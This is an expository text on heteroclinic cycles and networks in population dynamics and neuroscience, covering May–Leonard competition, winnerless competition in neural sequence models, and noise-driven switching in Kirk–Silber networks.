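Jaramillo, Mrad and Stepien (2023), in *Dynamics of a linearly-perturbed May–Leonard competition model*, let each species mutate into each of the others at a rate μ. The first equation becomes

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁ − αx₂ − βx₃) + μ(x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁),

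and the other two change in the same way. At A, where only species 1 is present, species 2 and 3 now appear at rate μ. So A is no longer an equilibrium, and the faces of the state space are no longer invariant. Jaramillo and colleagues found no heteroclinic cycle in the altered system at small mutation rates. Over a wide range of α and β they found a limit cycle instead, on which the species still take turns but with a fixed period. They also note that Gilpin had obtained limit cycles as early as 1975 by adding a constant to the equations.

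If μ is small, this limit cycle passes close to the old saddles and has a long period. Mutation keeps a declining species from falling much below μ divided by its rate of decay, so the species again recovers from a minimum level. In the running example with μ = 10⁻⁶, recovery takes roughly 60 time units, and a full round of three visits takes about 180. The dwell time depends on the logarithm of μ much as it depended on the logarithm of the noise strength, but the new system keeps this rhythm without noise.

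Too much mutation stops the rotation. Near the coexistence point, which stays where it was, a small displacement grows at the rate

(α + β − 2)/(2(1 + α + β)) − 3μ.

For α = 1.3 and β = 0.8, the first term is about 0.016, so the rate becomes negative once μ exceeds 0.0054. A mutation rate just above half a per cent per time unit therefore removes the instability that drives the populations toward the saddles. Small displacements then die away, and the three species can coexist at constant levels.

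These equations allow a hundredth of a mutant to start growing at once, but in a real population the next species can't start growing until there is a whole individual. Barendregt and Thomas show the consequences in a third model, based on the nerve cells that control feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Three pools of neurons inhibit one another in a cycle, and inactive neurons occasionally switch on by themselves. Barendregt and Thomas compare this spontaneous activation to immigration because it can restart a pool that has gone completely silent.

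Let each pool contain Ω neurons, each of which switches on spontaneously at a rate μ/τ, where τ sets the time scale. If Ω and μ are small, the system spends most of its time waiting near a saddle for the first neuron of the next pool to switch on. The average wait is τ/(Ωμ). A round contains three waits, so its average length is about

3τ/(Ωμ),

with a standard deviation of 58 per cent of the average. If τ = 1, Ω = 100 and μ = 10⁻⁵, for instance, a round takes 3,000 time units on average, give or take about 1,700. Halving μ doubles the average, whereas the logarithmic law would predict a small increase. As the pools get larger, the waits become unimportant, and the average approaches the period of the deterministic limit cycle.

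Similar reasoning applies to animals. In the running example with a million individuals, the descendants of a single immigrant need about 69 time units to take over, if they survive. If a suitable immigrant arrives once in 1,000 time units, the wait for one largely determines how long the current winner stays dominant. The species still take over in the same order, because only one of the two missing species can invade at each saddle, but the timing of the rounds is much less regular than under the logarithmic law.

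### Bacteria in flasks and on plates

The best-known laboratory case involves three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One produces a toxin called colicin, another is resistant to it and the third is susceptible. The producer kills the susceptible strain. The resistant strain outgrows the producer because making the toxin slows growth, and the susceptible strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance also slows growth. Kerr and colleagues studied these strains in *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock-paper-scissors* (2002).

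They grew the strains together in well-mixed flasks and on Petri dishes, where bacteria interact mainly with their neighbours. According to a 2006 paper by Reichenbach and colleagues, two of the strains in the flasks died out after some time, and the three never coexisted. On the dishes, the strains formed separate patches and all three persisted.

May and Leonard predicted the flask result, but the neutral model that Reichenbach and colleagues used to describe the flask also eventually leaves a single survivor. The speed of the extinctions counts against the neutral model. In a culture of a hundred million cells that starts with the strains in similar proportions, neutral drift would take on the order of a hundred million generations to cause these extinctions, which is thousands of years at ten generations a day. The bacteria must therefore have moved toward the boundary much faster than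 chance alone would take them, unless one strain was very rare at the start.

Space protects the strains on a dish only if the bacteria do not move too much. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, used simulations to look for the limit on movement. They placed three species on a square lattice where each site holds one individual or is empty. An individual can kill a neighbour according to the cyclic order, reproduce into an empty neighbouring site, swap places with a neighbour or move into an empty site. The mobility M is proportional to the fraction of the lattice that an individual typically explores in one unit of time.

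They used lattices from 20 × 20 to 200 × 200 sites, ran each simulation 500 to 2,000 times and recorded how often two species had died out after a time equal to the number of sites. As the lattices grew, the probability of extinction tended to zero below a threshold of M = (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴ and to one above it. This threshold applies when killing and reproduction happen at equal rates, and it shifts if the rates change.

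The threshold comes from the size of the patterns. At low mobility, the species form rotating spirals, in which a band of each species advances into the band it can beat. The width of the spirals grows with the square root of M. Once they are too large for the lattice, they vanish and one species takes over. Rulands and colleagues report that below the threshold, the time to extinction grows exponentially with the size of the system, whereas in a well-mixed population it grows as the logarithm of N.

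While the spirals persist, all three species are common somewhere on the lattice at every moment, so the lattice as a whole does not go round the heteroclinic cycle. Within a small patch, though, one species replaces another in the cyclic order as the arms of a spiral pass over it. Neighbouring patches supply the next species before the current one has been dominant for long. This supply acts as regular immigration, so the patch's visits to each single-species state do not keep lengthening.

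Reichenbach and colleagues converted their threshold into a prediction for real bacteria. For bacteria that go through ten generations a day on a dish 10 centimetres across, the critical mobility is about 500 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* swimming in very soft agar can have a mobility above 1,000, and firmer agar reduces this considerably. An experimenter could therefore cross the threshold by changing the firmness of the agar. They were proposing an experiment, and the threshold itself comes from simulations.

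### Lizards, and the search for slowing in real data

The standard field example is the side-blotched lizard of California, which Sinervo and Lively described in *The rock-scissors-paper game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996). The males come in three colours with different ways of finding mates. Aggressive orange males outcompete the less aggressive blue ones. Yellow males sneak into the orange males' large territories and mate there, but blue males keep them out of theirs. In six years of field data, the proportions of the three types rose and fell in turn.

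Six years is too short a record to test whether each visit lasts longer than the one before. If each type leads for at least one breeding season, the data cover two rounds at most. Mutation and immigration would also allow the lizards to cycle with a steady period, as on Jaramillo and colleagues' limit cycle, so if a longer record showed regular oscillations, it would be evidence for cyclic dominance but against continued slowing.

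Other possible cases include invertebrates on coral reefs and rodents in the Greenland tundra. Rulands and colleagues note that these systems are hard to analyse quantitatively because the animals reproduce slowly and occupy large areas, which is one reason experimenters turned to bacteria. Jaramillo and colleagues consider cyclic competition rare in nature.

The lizards and the bacteria show cyclic dominance, meaning that each type can displace one of the others in a closed chain. Showing that a population is approaching a heteroclinic cycle would also require evidence that successive periods of dominance lengthen by a roughly constant factor and that the rarest type becomes rarer each time. None of these observations provides that evidence. The flask experiment comes closest because it ended in extinction, but two strains can die out before the population completes a single round.

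Such slowing would be hard to observe even where it occurs. In the running example, a closed population of a million makes five visits, less than two full rounds, before a species disappears. Immigration would let the population continue, but it would also stop the visits from lengthening at about the point where extinction would otherwise occur. The best place to look would be a very large, well-mixed culture without immigration. With a trillion cells, an experimenter could observe up to seven visits, but would have to count the rarest strain accurately when it made up far less than a millionth of the total.

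## Winnerless competition in models of neural sequences

Groups of neurons can inhibit one another much as competing species do. Around 2000, the physicist Mikhail Rabinovich and his colleagues replaced the species in May and Leonard's equations with such groups, and called the principle winnerless competition. One of their main goals was to explain how a brain represents a smell.

The neural response to an odour has to differ from the response to a similar odour but stay much the same each time the odour returns, even though neurons are noisy and the network never starts in exactly the same state. Rabinovich, Varona and Afraimovich (2003) argue in *Information Dynamics in Neural Systems* that these two requirements, sensitivity and robustness, contradict each other in any network that computes with attractors in the traditional way.

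In a Hopfield network, the standard example of an attractor network, each memory is a point attractor. A stimulus sets the network's initial state, and the network settles at the attractor whose basin contains that state. If the basins are wide, noise does little harm, but two similar odours will probably fall into the same basin and get the same response. The network can tell similar odours apart if the basins are narrow, but noise may then make it respond differently to two puffs of the same odour.

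Storage is limited too. According to the review *Heteroclinic networks for brain dynamics* (2023), a Hopfield network of N neurons can hold fewer than 0.14N patterns before errors become frequent. The antennal lobe, the first relay for smell in an insect's brain, has 830 output neurons in the locust, which would allow about 116 odours. Sequences offer far more possibilities. Nine groups of neurons that are each either on or off have 512 combinations, but there are 125,628 closed sequences of three or more of the nine in which no group appears twice. (No single set of connections could produce all of them.)

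The argument against fixed points works only if the attractors exist before the stimulus arrives. A sustained stimulus can also change the equations, so that each odour gives the network a single attractor of its own. The network's long-term activity then depends on the odour but not on the starting state. Rabinovich, Huerta and colleagues propose this in *Sensory Coding with Dynamically Competitive Networks*, with a route past several saddles as the attractor. A fixed point that depended on the odour would also meet both requirements, so the evidence for saddles has to come from the recordings.

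### The rate model

The generalized Lotka–Volterra model is

da_i/dt = a_i(σ_i(S) − Σ_j ρ_ij a_j).

Here a_i is the firing rate of group i, S is the stimulus, σ_i(S) is the drive group i receives from it, and ρ_ij is how strongly group j inhibits group i. The two subscripts distinguish ρ_ij from the saddle ratio ρ. The sum includes each group's inhibition of itself, with ρ_ii = 1, so a group that is active alone settles at a firing rate equal to its drive.

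These are the May–Leonard equations when there are three groups, every drive equals 1, ρ₁₂ = ρ₂₃ = ρ₃₁ = α, and ρ₂₁ = ρ₃₂ = ρ₁₃ = β. Group 2 inhibits group 1 strongly and group 1 inhibits group 2 weakly, so group 2 takes over from group 1.

If inhibition is symmetric, meaning that ρ_ij = ρ_ji for every pair, no sequence can repeat. The quantity

V = −Σ_i σ_i a_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j ρ_ij a_i a_j

then falls along every path until the network comes to rest. To go round a cycle, the network would have to go downhill at every step and end up at the height where it started. Afraimovich, Rabinovich and Varona (2004), in *Heteroclinic Contours in Neural Ensembles and the Winnerless Competition Principle*, give the two outcomes for N groups that all inhibit one another with the same strength, c. If c is below 1, they all stay active at the rate 1/(1 + c(N − 1)). If it is above 1, one group wins and silences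 the rest, and which one it is depends on the starting state.

Asymmetric inhibition removes this obstacle, but its overall strength still matters. If α = 1.3 and β = 0.8 are again used and both are multiplied by the same factor, the three groups take turns indefinitely only when that factor is between about 0.95 and 1.25. Below this range, α + β is less than 2 and the groups settle into steady joint activity. Above it, both constants exceed 1 and the first group to get well ahead wins permanently. *Model of the Songbird Nucleus HVC as a Network* (2016) describes a similar transition in an earlier model by Rabinovich's group, where stronger synapses turn stable states into saddles.

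### How a stimulus selects a sequence

While group i dominates, a nearly silent group k grows at the rate

σ_k − ρ_ki σ_i.

Group k can therefore take over only if its drive is more than ρ_ki times the drive of the dominant group. With α = 1.3, β = 0.8 and equal drives, group 2 grows at rate 0.2 while group 1 dominates. If a different stimulus lowers the drive of group 2 to 0.7, its growth rate falls to −0.1. Group 3 cannot grow either, so the rotation stops with group 1 active. The rotation continues only if each group's drive is more than 80 per cent of its predecessor's.

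A stimulus can also determine which groups take part in the sequence. In the model of Rabinovich and colleagues, a group without input has a drive of about −1 and soon falls silent. One odour might drive groups 1, 2 and 3, which fire in that order, while another drives groups 1, 4 and 3. If the inhibition between each pair has the right asymmetry, the same network produces both sequences.

However, changing the drive alone can't reverse a cycle. For the order 1, 2, 3, the ratios σ₂/σ₁, σ₃/σ₂ and σ₁/σ₃ must exceed ρ₂₁, ρ₃₂ and ρ₁₃ respectively. The three ratios multiply to 1, so the product of these inhibition strengths must be less than 1. For the opposite order, each ratio must be smaller than the corresponding inhibition strength, so the product of the strengths must be greater than 1. To reverse the order, a stimulus must therefore change the inhibition. Afraimovich and colleagues allow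 for this because the neurons that carry the inhibition usually receive the stimulus as well.

Rabinovich and colleagues simulated a triplet of groups with two stimuli, (0.721, 0.089, 0.737) and (0.189, 0.037, 0.342), and reported markedly different firing patterns. In their equations, an input must exceed 0.4 to start activity from rest. All three inputs in the second stimulus are below this, so it is unclear what started the second pattern. They then joined three triplets into a network of nine groups and tested whether its response depended on the starting state. They chose random starting states near rest and measured how strongly the activity from each correlated with a reference run, shifting the two in time to make the correlation as low as possible.

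Over windows of 200 time units, the correlation was about 0.84 with strong inhibition between the triplets and 0.75 with weak inhibition. Over windows of 400 units, it fell to about 0.5 with weak inhibition. Rabinovich and colleagues call the 0.84 correlation "84% reproducibility", but it measures similarity over a short stretch of a stimulus that lasted at least 3,000 units. The correlation would be expected to fall over longer windows if the runs followed the same order and drifted apart in time, but it could also fall if the order changed.

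### Stable heteroclinic channels

An odour response may last only a second or two, so the theory also has to cover sequences that never close into a cycle. Afraimovich, Zhigulin and Rabinovich (2004), in *On the origin of reproducible sequential activity in neural circuits*, consider a chain of saddles that meets two conditions:

- Each saddle has exactly one unstable direction, and the path that leaves along it leads to the next saddle.
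- At each saddle, the weakest contraction is stronger than the expansion.

The first condition fixes the order, because a path near a saddle has only one way out. The second keeps the path close to the chain. If a path enters the neighbourhood of a saddle at a small distance η from the incoming route, it leaves at a distance of about cη^ρ from the outgoing one, where c is a constant and ρ is the saddle ratio. With c = 1 and ρ = 1.5, a distance of 0.01 becomes 0.001 after one saddle and about 0.00003 after two. With ρ = 0.8, the same initial distance grows to about 0.025 and then 0.05.

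A stable heteroclinic channel is the tube around such a chain. Paths enter the tube and follow it from saddle to saddle. *Neuronal Sequence Models for Bayesian Online Inference* (2020) points out that events in a channel occur in a reproducible order, though their exact timing may fluctuate.

A rate model of the pyloric circuit, a small network that controls part of a lobster's stomach, gives a sequence of three groups with unequal rates. Ashwin, Karabacak and Nowotny (2011), in *Criteria for robustness of heteroclinic cycles in neural microcircuits*, list its inhibition strengths for the case without a stimulus: ρ₁₂ = 1.25, ρ₁₃ = 0, ρ₂₁ = 0.875, ρ₂₃ = 1.25 and ρ₃₂ = 0.625, with ρ₃₁ anywhere above 2. With every drive equal to 1 and ρ₃₁ = 2.5, the silent groups grow or decay at these rates:

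| | While group 1 dominates | While group 2 dominates | While group 3 dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | – | −0.25 | +1 |
| Group 2 | +0.125 | – | −0.25 |
| Group 3 | −1.5 | +0.375 | – |

Each column has one positive entry, so each saddle has one exit and the groups dominate in the order 1, 2, 3. Suppose group 1 dominates for 10 time units. Group 3 decays at rate 1.5 during this time, then takes 15/0.375 = 40 units to recover while group 2 dominates. Group 1 decays at rate 0.25 over those 40 units, then recovers in 10 while group 3 dominates. Group 2 decays at rate 0.25 over those 10 units, then takes 20 to recover, so the second visit to group 1 lasts twice as long as the first. The next visits to groups 2 and 3 last 80 and 20 units, and every round takes twice as long as the one before.

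This example satisfies the second condition only at group 1. At group 2 the expansion rate is 0.375 and the weakest contraction rate is 0.25, and at group 3 they are 1 and 0.25. The cycle still attracts, because the strong contraction at group 1 more than compensates for the weak contraction at groups 2 and 3. In an open chain, the network passes each saddle only once, so it has less opportunity to correct an error.

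### The locust's antennal lobe

The recordings that motivated the theory came from insects, mainly locusts. According to Rabinovich and colleagues, an odour probably excites no more than a fifth of the 830 output neurons. The excited neurons fire in a shared rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second. Each also has its own slower pattern that depends on the odour, so the set of active neurons keeps changing while the odour is present. These changes recur when the same odour is presented again.

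Rabinovich and colleagues modelled this as a path that keeps moving between saddles until the stimulus ends. They warned that they could observe the response only for a limited time, because the smell receptors adapt within several seconds. In *Transient Dynamics versus Fixed Points in Odor Representations by Locust Antennal Lobe Projection Neurons*, Mazor and Laurent (2005) examined responses to longer exposure. They presented five odours in pulses of 0.3 to 10 seconds and described the population's activity by the firing rates of all the recorded neurons in successive 50-millisecond steps.

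Activity in the antennal lobe changed for one to two seconds after the odour arrived. It then settled at a fixed point, where it stayed for at least 8 seconds, and changed again for a few seconds after the odour stopped. Each odour had a different fixed point, but the odours were easiest to tell apart during the changes before and after it. The neurons that receive the lobe's output responded least while the activity was at the fixed point.

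This finding supports the view that the transient carries much of the information, but it counts against a cycle that runs for as long as the odour lasts. It fits an open channel that ends at an attractor, but it also fits a network without saddles, because almost any system takes some route to its resting state, and that route usually depends on the stimulus. Evidence for saddles would be a series of pauses along the route, where activity slows before moving on, and a path through the state space can be reliable without them.

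### The balance organ of a mollusc

*Clione* is a small swimming sea slug that preys on other molluscs. It has two balance organs, called statocysts. In each one, a small stone presses on receptor neurons, whose signals indicate which way is down and normally keep the animal upright. During a hunt, *Clione* instead swims in irregular loops and turns.

Varona and colleagues (2002), in *Winnerless competition between sensory neurons generates chaos*, suggested that the receptors themselves generate this irregular pattern. In their model, a hunting signal excites six receptor neurons that inhibit one another asymmetrically. The receptors become active in turn, but their activity is chaotic and never settles into a regular cycle. Venaille, Varona and Rabinovich (2005), in *Synchronization and coordination of sequences in two neural ensembles*, showed that two small model networks can coordinate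 their sequences even when these are chaotic. This is relevant to an animal with two such organs.

In *Dual sensory-motor function for a molluskan statocyst network* (2004), Levi and colleagues tested the role of the statocysts in search behaviour. They used the drug physostigmine to evoke this behaviour in live animals and the corresponding nerve signals in an isolated nervous system. Neither preparation produced the search pattern after they removed the statocysts. In the isolated nervous system, statocyst receptor activity correlated with search episodes. The preparation's orientation was fixed, so changes in the direction of gravity could not have caused the correlation. In a 2005 paper, the same group reported that electrically stimulating the statocyst network could start the search pattern and that removing even a few receptors changed the pattern substantially.

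These experiments are stronger than the locust recordings in one respect, because the researchers intervened in the circuit and changed its output. They show that a sensory network can help generate a motor pattern from its own activity. However, the saddles exist only in the model, and the experiments do not show that the receptors repeat a fixed order, though an irregular hunt does not require one.

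### Taste in the rat's cortex

Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Natural stimuli evoke dynamic sequences of states in sensory cortical ensembles*, recorded from small groups of neurons in the gustatory cortex of awake rats given sweet, salty, sour and bitter tastes. They analysed the firing with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assumes the network is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own set of firing rates, and estimates when the network switches state.

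Each taste evoked a characteristic sequence of states. The order was reliable, but the times of the switches varied from trial to trial. Averaging the firing over many trials, as is common, blurs these abrupt switches into gradual changes.

A noisy channel would produce reliable order and variable timing, and this experiment comes closest of the three to the theory. But the same combination can arise without saddles. Miller and Katz (2010), in *Stochastic Transitions between Neural States in Taste Processing and Decision-Making*, reproduced the results with a network that moves between stable states only when noise pushes it. *Metastable attractors explain the variable timing of stable behavioral action sequences* (2020) gives a similar explanation for rats that had learned a fixed series of actions, based on recordings from the secondary motor cortex.

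The variability of visit lengths could in principle distinguish these explanations. When noise has to push a network out of an attractor, the chance of leaving is about the same at every moment, so the standard deviation of the visit length is about equal to the mean. Near a saddle, the network starts to leave as soon as it arrives, so visit lengths vary less. In the ecological example with very weak noise, their standard deviation was only 8 per cent of the mean. In a brain, where the noise might be a tenth of the size of the saddle's neighbourhood, it would be nearer half the mean, and an experimenter would need many visits to distinguish that from a standard deviation equal to the mean. The standard hidden Markov model assumes a constant chance of leaving each state, so it is a poor tool for testing that assumption.

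Huerta and Rabinovich themselves described another mechanism in *Reproducible sequence generation in random neural ensembles* (2004), which reports reproducible sequences in networks of randomly connected neurons. These sequences do not depend on a carefully arranged chain of saddles.

### Can a neural circuit contain a saddle cycle?

The main theoretical objection is that real circuits may lack the invariant sets that hold a heteroclinic cycle together. Ashwin and colleagues show that the cycle depends on these sets, using the same dimension count that explained the robustness of the May–Leonard cycle. Without invariant sets, a connection in an n-dimensional state space is robust only if the outgoing dimensions of one saddle and the incoming dimensions of the next add up to at least n + 1. Over a cycle of p saddles, these sums would have to total at least p(n + 1). But each saddle's own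 incoming and outgoing dimensions add up to n, so the total is only pn. At least one connection is therefore fragile, and no cycle of resting states survives every small change.

The Lotka–Volterra model avoids this because a silent group stays silent, as an extinct species stays extinct. With N groups, this gives 2^N invariant subspaces, one for each choice of silent groups. But a silent neuron can start firing again, either spontaneously or because a signal arrives. Afraimovich and colleagues' most general equation contains a stimulus term that does not depend on the group's own activity, so a silent group with input becomes active immediately. This term acts like immigration in an ecological model.

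More recent models still build in the invariance. For instance, Korotkov, Syundyukova and colleagues (2025), in *Heteroclinic networks in an ensemble of generalized Lotka-Volterra elements*, use equations that keep a silent group silent and a fully active group fully active.

Ashwin and colleagues applied their test to a more realistic model of three neurons in a ring, each of which inhibits one neighbour more strongly than the other. The equations track how much neurotransmitter each neuron releases and how much binds to its targets. In simulations, the path approached a cycle of three saddles, and the cycle seemed to survive whichever parameter they adjusted. At each saddle, contraction is only about 6 per cent faster than expansion.

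The ring's rotational symmetry does not explain this, because the cycle fails the test if symmetry is the only constraint. It passes if a synapse that has reached its maximum level of bound neurotransmitter stays exactly at that level. Changing the listed parameters preserves this rule, so the cycle's survival in those simulations shows little about how it would respond to other changes. For example, a small leak that kept the synapses just below saturation would usually destroy the cycle.

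With four or more identical neurons, the coupling alone can be enough to produce a heteroclinic cycle. If every neuron affects every other in the same way, two neurons in the same state receive the same input and stay synchronized. Each possible pattern of synchrony therefore defines an invariant subspace, whatever the neurons' internal dynamics. Ashwin and colleagues simulated four spiking neurons that form two synchronized pairs. One pair separates and re-forms with a different timing relative to the other pair, and then the other pair does the same. The cycle connects two saddles that are periodic firing patterns rather than resting states.

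This answers the objection only for identical neurons, and real neurons differ. It also changes what the sequence consists of, because the states differ in which neurons fire together and when, rather than in which are active. For periodic saddles, a cycle can survive every small change without invariant subspaces. But Ashwin and colleagues point out that such a cycle cannot be asymptotically stable, because some paths that leave one saddle along its unstable directions miss the next.

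Bolelli, Greco and Prandi (2026), in *Modeling sequential cognitive states via population-level cortical dynamics*, raise a further difficulty. They study a standard equation for interacting populations of neurons, known as a discrete neural field:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + F(Σ_i W_ki x_i + b_k).

Here x_k is the activity of population k relative to a baseline, W_ki is the effect of population i on it, b_k is a positive constant input and F is an increasing function with F(0) = 0. Suppose that each population has a resting state in which it is active at some positive level c_i and all the others are at zero. For population k to stay at zero while i is active, inhibition must cancel its input exactly, so

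W_ki = −b_k/c_i.

The resting states therefore fix all the connections between different populations. Dividing each W_ki by b_k c_k gives −1/(c_i c_k), which is the same in both directions, so the inhibition is symmetric apart from a rescaling. An energy function then exists, as in the symmetric Lotka–Volterra model, and it rules out heteroclinic cycles and periodic orbits. In the general Lotka–Volterra model, by contrast, a silent group can remain silent at any strength of inhibition, so the strengths can be chosen to set an order.

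Bolelli and colleagues prove this for a wider class of states, in which several populations may be active at once, provided the states meet a further condition. Under mild assumptions, no cycle or periodic orbit can visit two of the chosen states even after small changes to the connections. But the theorem does not exclude all rhythms in such networks. Three populations that inhibit one another strongly in a ring can oscillate indefinitely around a single resting state, without a series of saddles to visit.

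To recover a sequence, Bolelli and colleagues treat each variable of the Lotka–Volterra model as a weighted sum of the activity of many populations. A large enough network can then approximate the Lotka–Volterra equations as closely as desired. The approximation usually breaks the connections between the saddles. But under certain conditions on the rates and on how the connections break, the network has an attracting periodic orbit in a channel around the original heteroclinic cycle. Afraimovich and colleagues had already noted in 2004 that a small change to the three-group model can replace the cycle with a nearby limit cycle.

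The order stays the same and each round takes the same time, as on the limit cycles that mutation produces among species. The objection therefore rules out the exact saddle cycle in most realistic circuits, but not the sequence. It also means that a regular neural rhythm does not count against winnerless competition in this looser sense, which makes the theory harder to test.

Bolelli and colleagues applied the construction to three phases of meditation: sustained attention, mind wandering and awareness of being distracted. They wrote Lotka–Volterra equations for the cycle and trained a network to approximate them. In simulations, the network approached a periodic orbit through the three phases. They present this as a proof of concept, not as a model of the neural mechanism.

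## Networks of saddles with a choice of exit

Most of the cycles so far have only one way out of each saddle. Suppose the satellite has a fourth task. After recording data (B), it either sends them to the ground (C) or, if no ground station is in range, compresses them for later (D). Either way, it then charges its battery (A). There are now two cycles, A–B–C and A–B–D, which share the connection from A to B, and B has two exits.

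A heteroclinic network is a connected set of finitely many heteroclinic cycles. Kirk and Silber studied this four-saddle example in 1994, and it is now known as the Kirk–Silber network. They gave no equations for it, but Castro, Postlethwaite and Rucklidge (2025), in *Visibility of heteroclinic networks*, supply some. In the form used for populations, with S for the total population, they are

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − S − c₂₁x₂ + e₃₁x₃ + e₄₁x₄)

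dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − S + e₁₂x₁ − c₃₂x₃ − c₄₂x₄)

dx₃/dt = x₃(1 − S − c₁₃x₁ + e₂₃x₂ − t₄₃x₄)

dx₄/dt = x₄(1 − S − c₁₄x₁ + e₂₄x₂ − t₃₄x₃).

Species 1 to 4 dominate at A to D respectively. All the constants are positive. The first subscript is the dominant species and the second is the species that grows or declines. Near B, for example, species 3 grows at rate e₂₃ and species 4 at rate e₂₄, and whichever becomes common first displaces species 2.

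### Why neither cycle attracts every nearby path

The connecting orbit from B to D contains states arbitrarily close to B, and so to the cycle A–B–C, but the paths from these states go to D. So A–B–C can't attract every nearby path, and the same argument applies to A–B–D. Rodrigues (2017), in *Attractors in complex networks*, states the general rule that no single cycle within a larger network is asymptotically stable. A cycle is asymptotically stable if all paths that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it.

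A path can also leave a cycle after going round it several times. This example uses the rates from the running example, 0.3 for contraction and 0.2 for expansion, except that species 4 grows at 0.5 near B. Species 3 and 4 each decline at 0.1 while the other dominates. The table shows a path that starts on the cycle A–B–C with species 4 at a population of one millionth.

| Visit | Saddle | Length of visit | Species 4 at the end |
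|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10.0 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | B | 15.0 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | C | 22.5 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | A | 33.8 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

On the second visit to B, species 4 needs about 43 time units to become common and species 3 needs about 51, so the path goes to D. It then stays on the cycle A–B–D, because species 3 loses more in each round than it gains. Castro and colleagues simulated a similar path, which went round one cycle three times before switching to the other.

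For a cycle to keep its paths, their conditions require that the species it leaves out decline over a full round, whichever saddle one starts counting from.

Paths can switch in only one direction. If each cycle attracts when the species it leaves out is absent, a switch from A–B–C to A–B–D requires e₂₄/c₁₄ to be greater than e₂₃/c₁₃. That is, species 4 must recover faster near B, relative to its decline near A, than species 3 does. The opposite switch requires the opposite inequality, so no choice of rates allows both, a result Castro and colleagues credit to Kirk and Silber. Without noise or input, a satellite controlled by this network would therefore end up either always sending its data or always compressing them. *How many points converge to a heteroclinic network in an aperiodic way?* (2024) adds that similar limits apply to larger networks that contain a Kirk–Silber network.

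Some other networks are less restricted. *A mechanism for switching near a heteroclinic network* (2009) describes one in which paths keep switching irregularly among the cycles. Castro and colleagues simulated a five-species version of rock-paper-scissors where each species beats two others. Depending on the rates, the path settled into a cycle of all five species, a cycle of only three, a longer repeating pattern that included all five, or an apparently irregular order.

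### Weaker kinds of attraction

Because asymptotic stability is too strict for a cycle within a network, mathematicians use two weaker notions. A cycle is essentially asymptotically stable if the share of nearby starting states whose paths stay close and converge to it tends to 1 as the neighbourhood shrinks. It is fragmentarily asymptotically stable if that share is positive in every neighbourhood, however small. (Milnor's definition of an attractor also allows the path to wander far away first.)

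But the stability of a network does not determine which parts of it a path will visit in the long run. The whole network was asymptotically stable in all four simulations with five species, even though two species died out in one of them. Castro and colleagues therefore propose calling a set visible if nearby paths eventually stay close to it and repeatedly come close to every part of it. The Kirk–Silber network as a whole is never visible.

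The opposite can happen too. If the saddle ratios of A–B–D multiply to exactly 1 and paths switch to it from A–B–C, neither cycle is stable under any of the usual definitions. In simulations, the system still follows a periodic orbit close to A–B–D.

### What decides the exit

Without noise, the starting state determines the exit. With the rates in the example, a path near B goes to C only if x₃ is greater than x₄ to the power 0.4, where both are fractions of the level at which a species counts as common. If species 4 is at one millionth, species 3 must be above 0.004. Among the states near B where both are below 1 per cent, only about 3 in 10,000 lead to C. This share shrinks further closer to B, because the region of states that lead to C tapers to a sharp point.

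Rodrigues proves more generally that in a typical attracting network whose saddles have only real eigenvalues, the connections that follow the fastest exit from each saddle form part of an attractor. The result requires every contraction rate at a saddle to be greater than that saddle's fastest expansion rate.

Noise gives the slower exit a chance on every visit. If the noise has the same strength ζ in every direction, the probability of the slower exit is roughly proportional to

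ζ^(e_fast/e_slow − 1)

when ζ is small. Ashwin and Postlethwaite tested this law in their 2013 paper with a simulated network of eight states. From state 1 the path goes to 2, then to 3 or 4. From 3 it goes to 5 or 6, from 4 to 7 or 8, and from any of those four back to 1. At each branch, the two exits had rates of 1.99 and 1.85, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.076. The simulations covered seven noise strengths from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹¹, with 5,000 rounds at each, and gave exponents of 0.072 to 0.074 at the three branches.

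With rates this close, making the noise a million times weaker reduces the probability of the slower exit by only a factor of about three. As the noise approaches zero, almost every round would be 1, 2, 3, 5, but the rounds still vary considerably even when the noise is very weak.

Recent visits can also influence the exit. When the path leaves state 3, the variable x₃ starts to decay. If it decays slowly, it may still be above the noise when the path next reaches state 2, which makes the path more likely to exit to state 3 rather than state 4. Ashwin and Postlethwaite produced this effect by weakening the decay of x₃ at states 5 and 1. After a round through state 5, the path went to state 3 at the next branch 95 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 78 per cent after rounds through states 6, 7 or 8. When they strengthened the decay at state 1, the figure was 71 to 72 per cent regardless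 of the previous round.

In such a network, the current state alone does not always determine the odds of the next exit, so predicting it may also require knowing the previous round.

Noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. If both exits have the same rate and the noise is normally distributed, the path goes to D about 70 per cent of the time when the noise is twice as strong in that direction, and about 94 per cent of the time when it is ten times as strong. Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2016, *Quantifying noisy attractors*) found evidence in simulations with weak noise that a suitable choice of noise strengths can approximate any set of exit probabilities, along with any sufficiently long mean dwell times.

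An input works the same way, except that someone or something outside the network chooses the direction. If the two exits have equal rates, a brief push toward D ten times the size of the noise will almost always send the path there, provided it comes early in the visit. With the unequal rates of the example, a push toward C would have to raise species 3 above 0.004 to overcome a species 4 population of one millionth. The next state then depends on the current state and the input, as in a simple computer. Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2015), in *Designing heteroclinic and excitable networks in phase space*, suggest using their networks for this kind of computation.

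### From a graph to equations

The networks so far came from given equations. One can also start from a directed graph, which is a list of states with arrows for the allowed transitions, and construct equations to match. The simpler of the two methods that Ashwin and Postlethwaite proposed in 2013 has three steps:

1. Give each state i its own variable x_i. The state is the point where x_i = 1 and every other variable is 0.
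2. Use the equations dx_j/dt = x_j(1 − Σ_i x_i² + Σ_i a_ij x_i²), with a_jj = 0. Near state i, the variable x_j then grows at rate a_ij.
3. If the graph has an arrow from i to j, make a_ij positive. Make all the other a_ij with i ≠ j negative.

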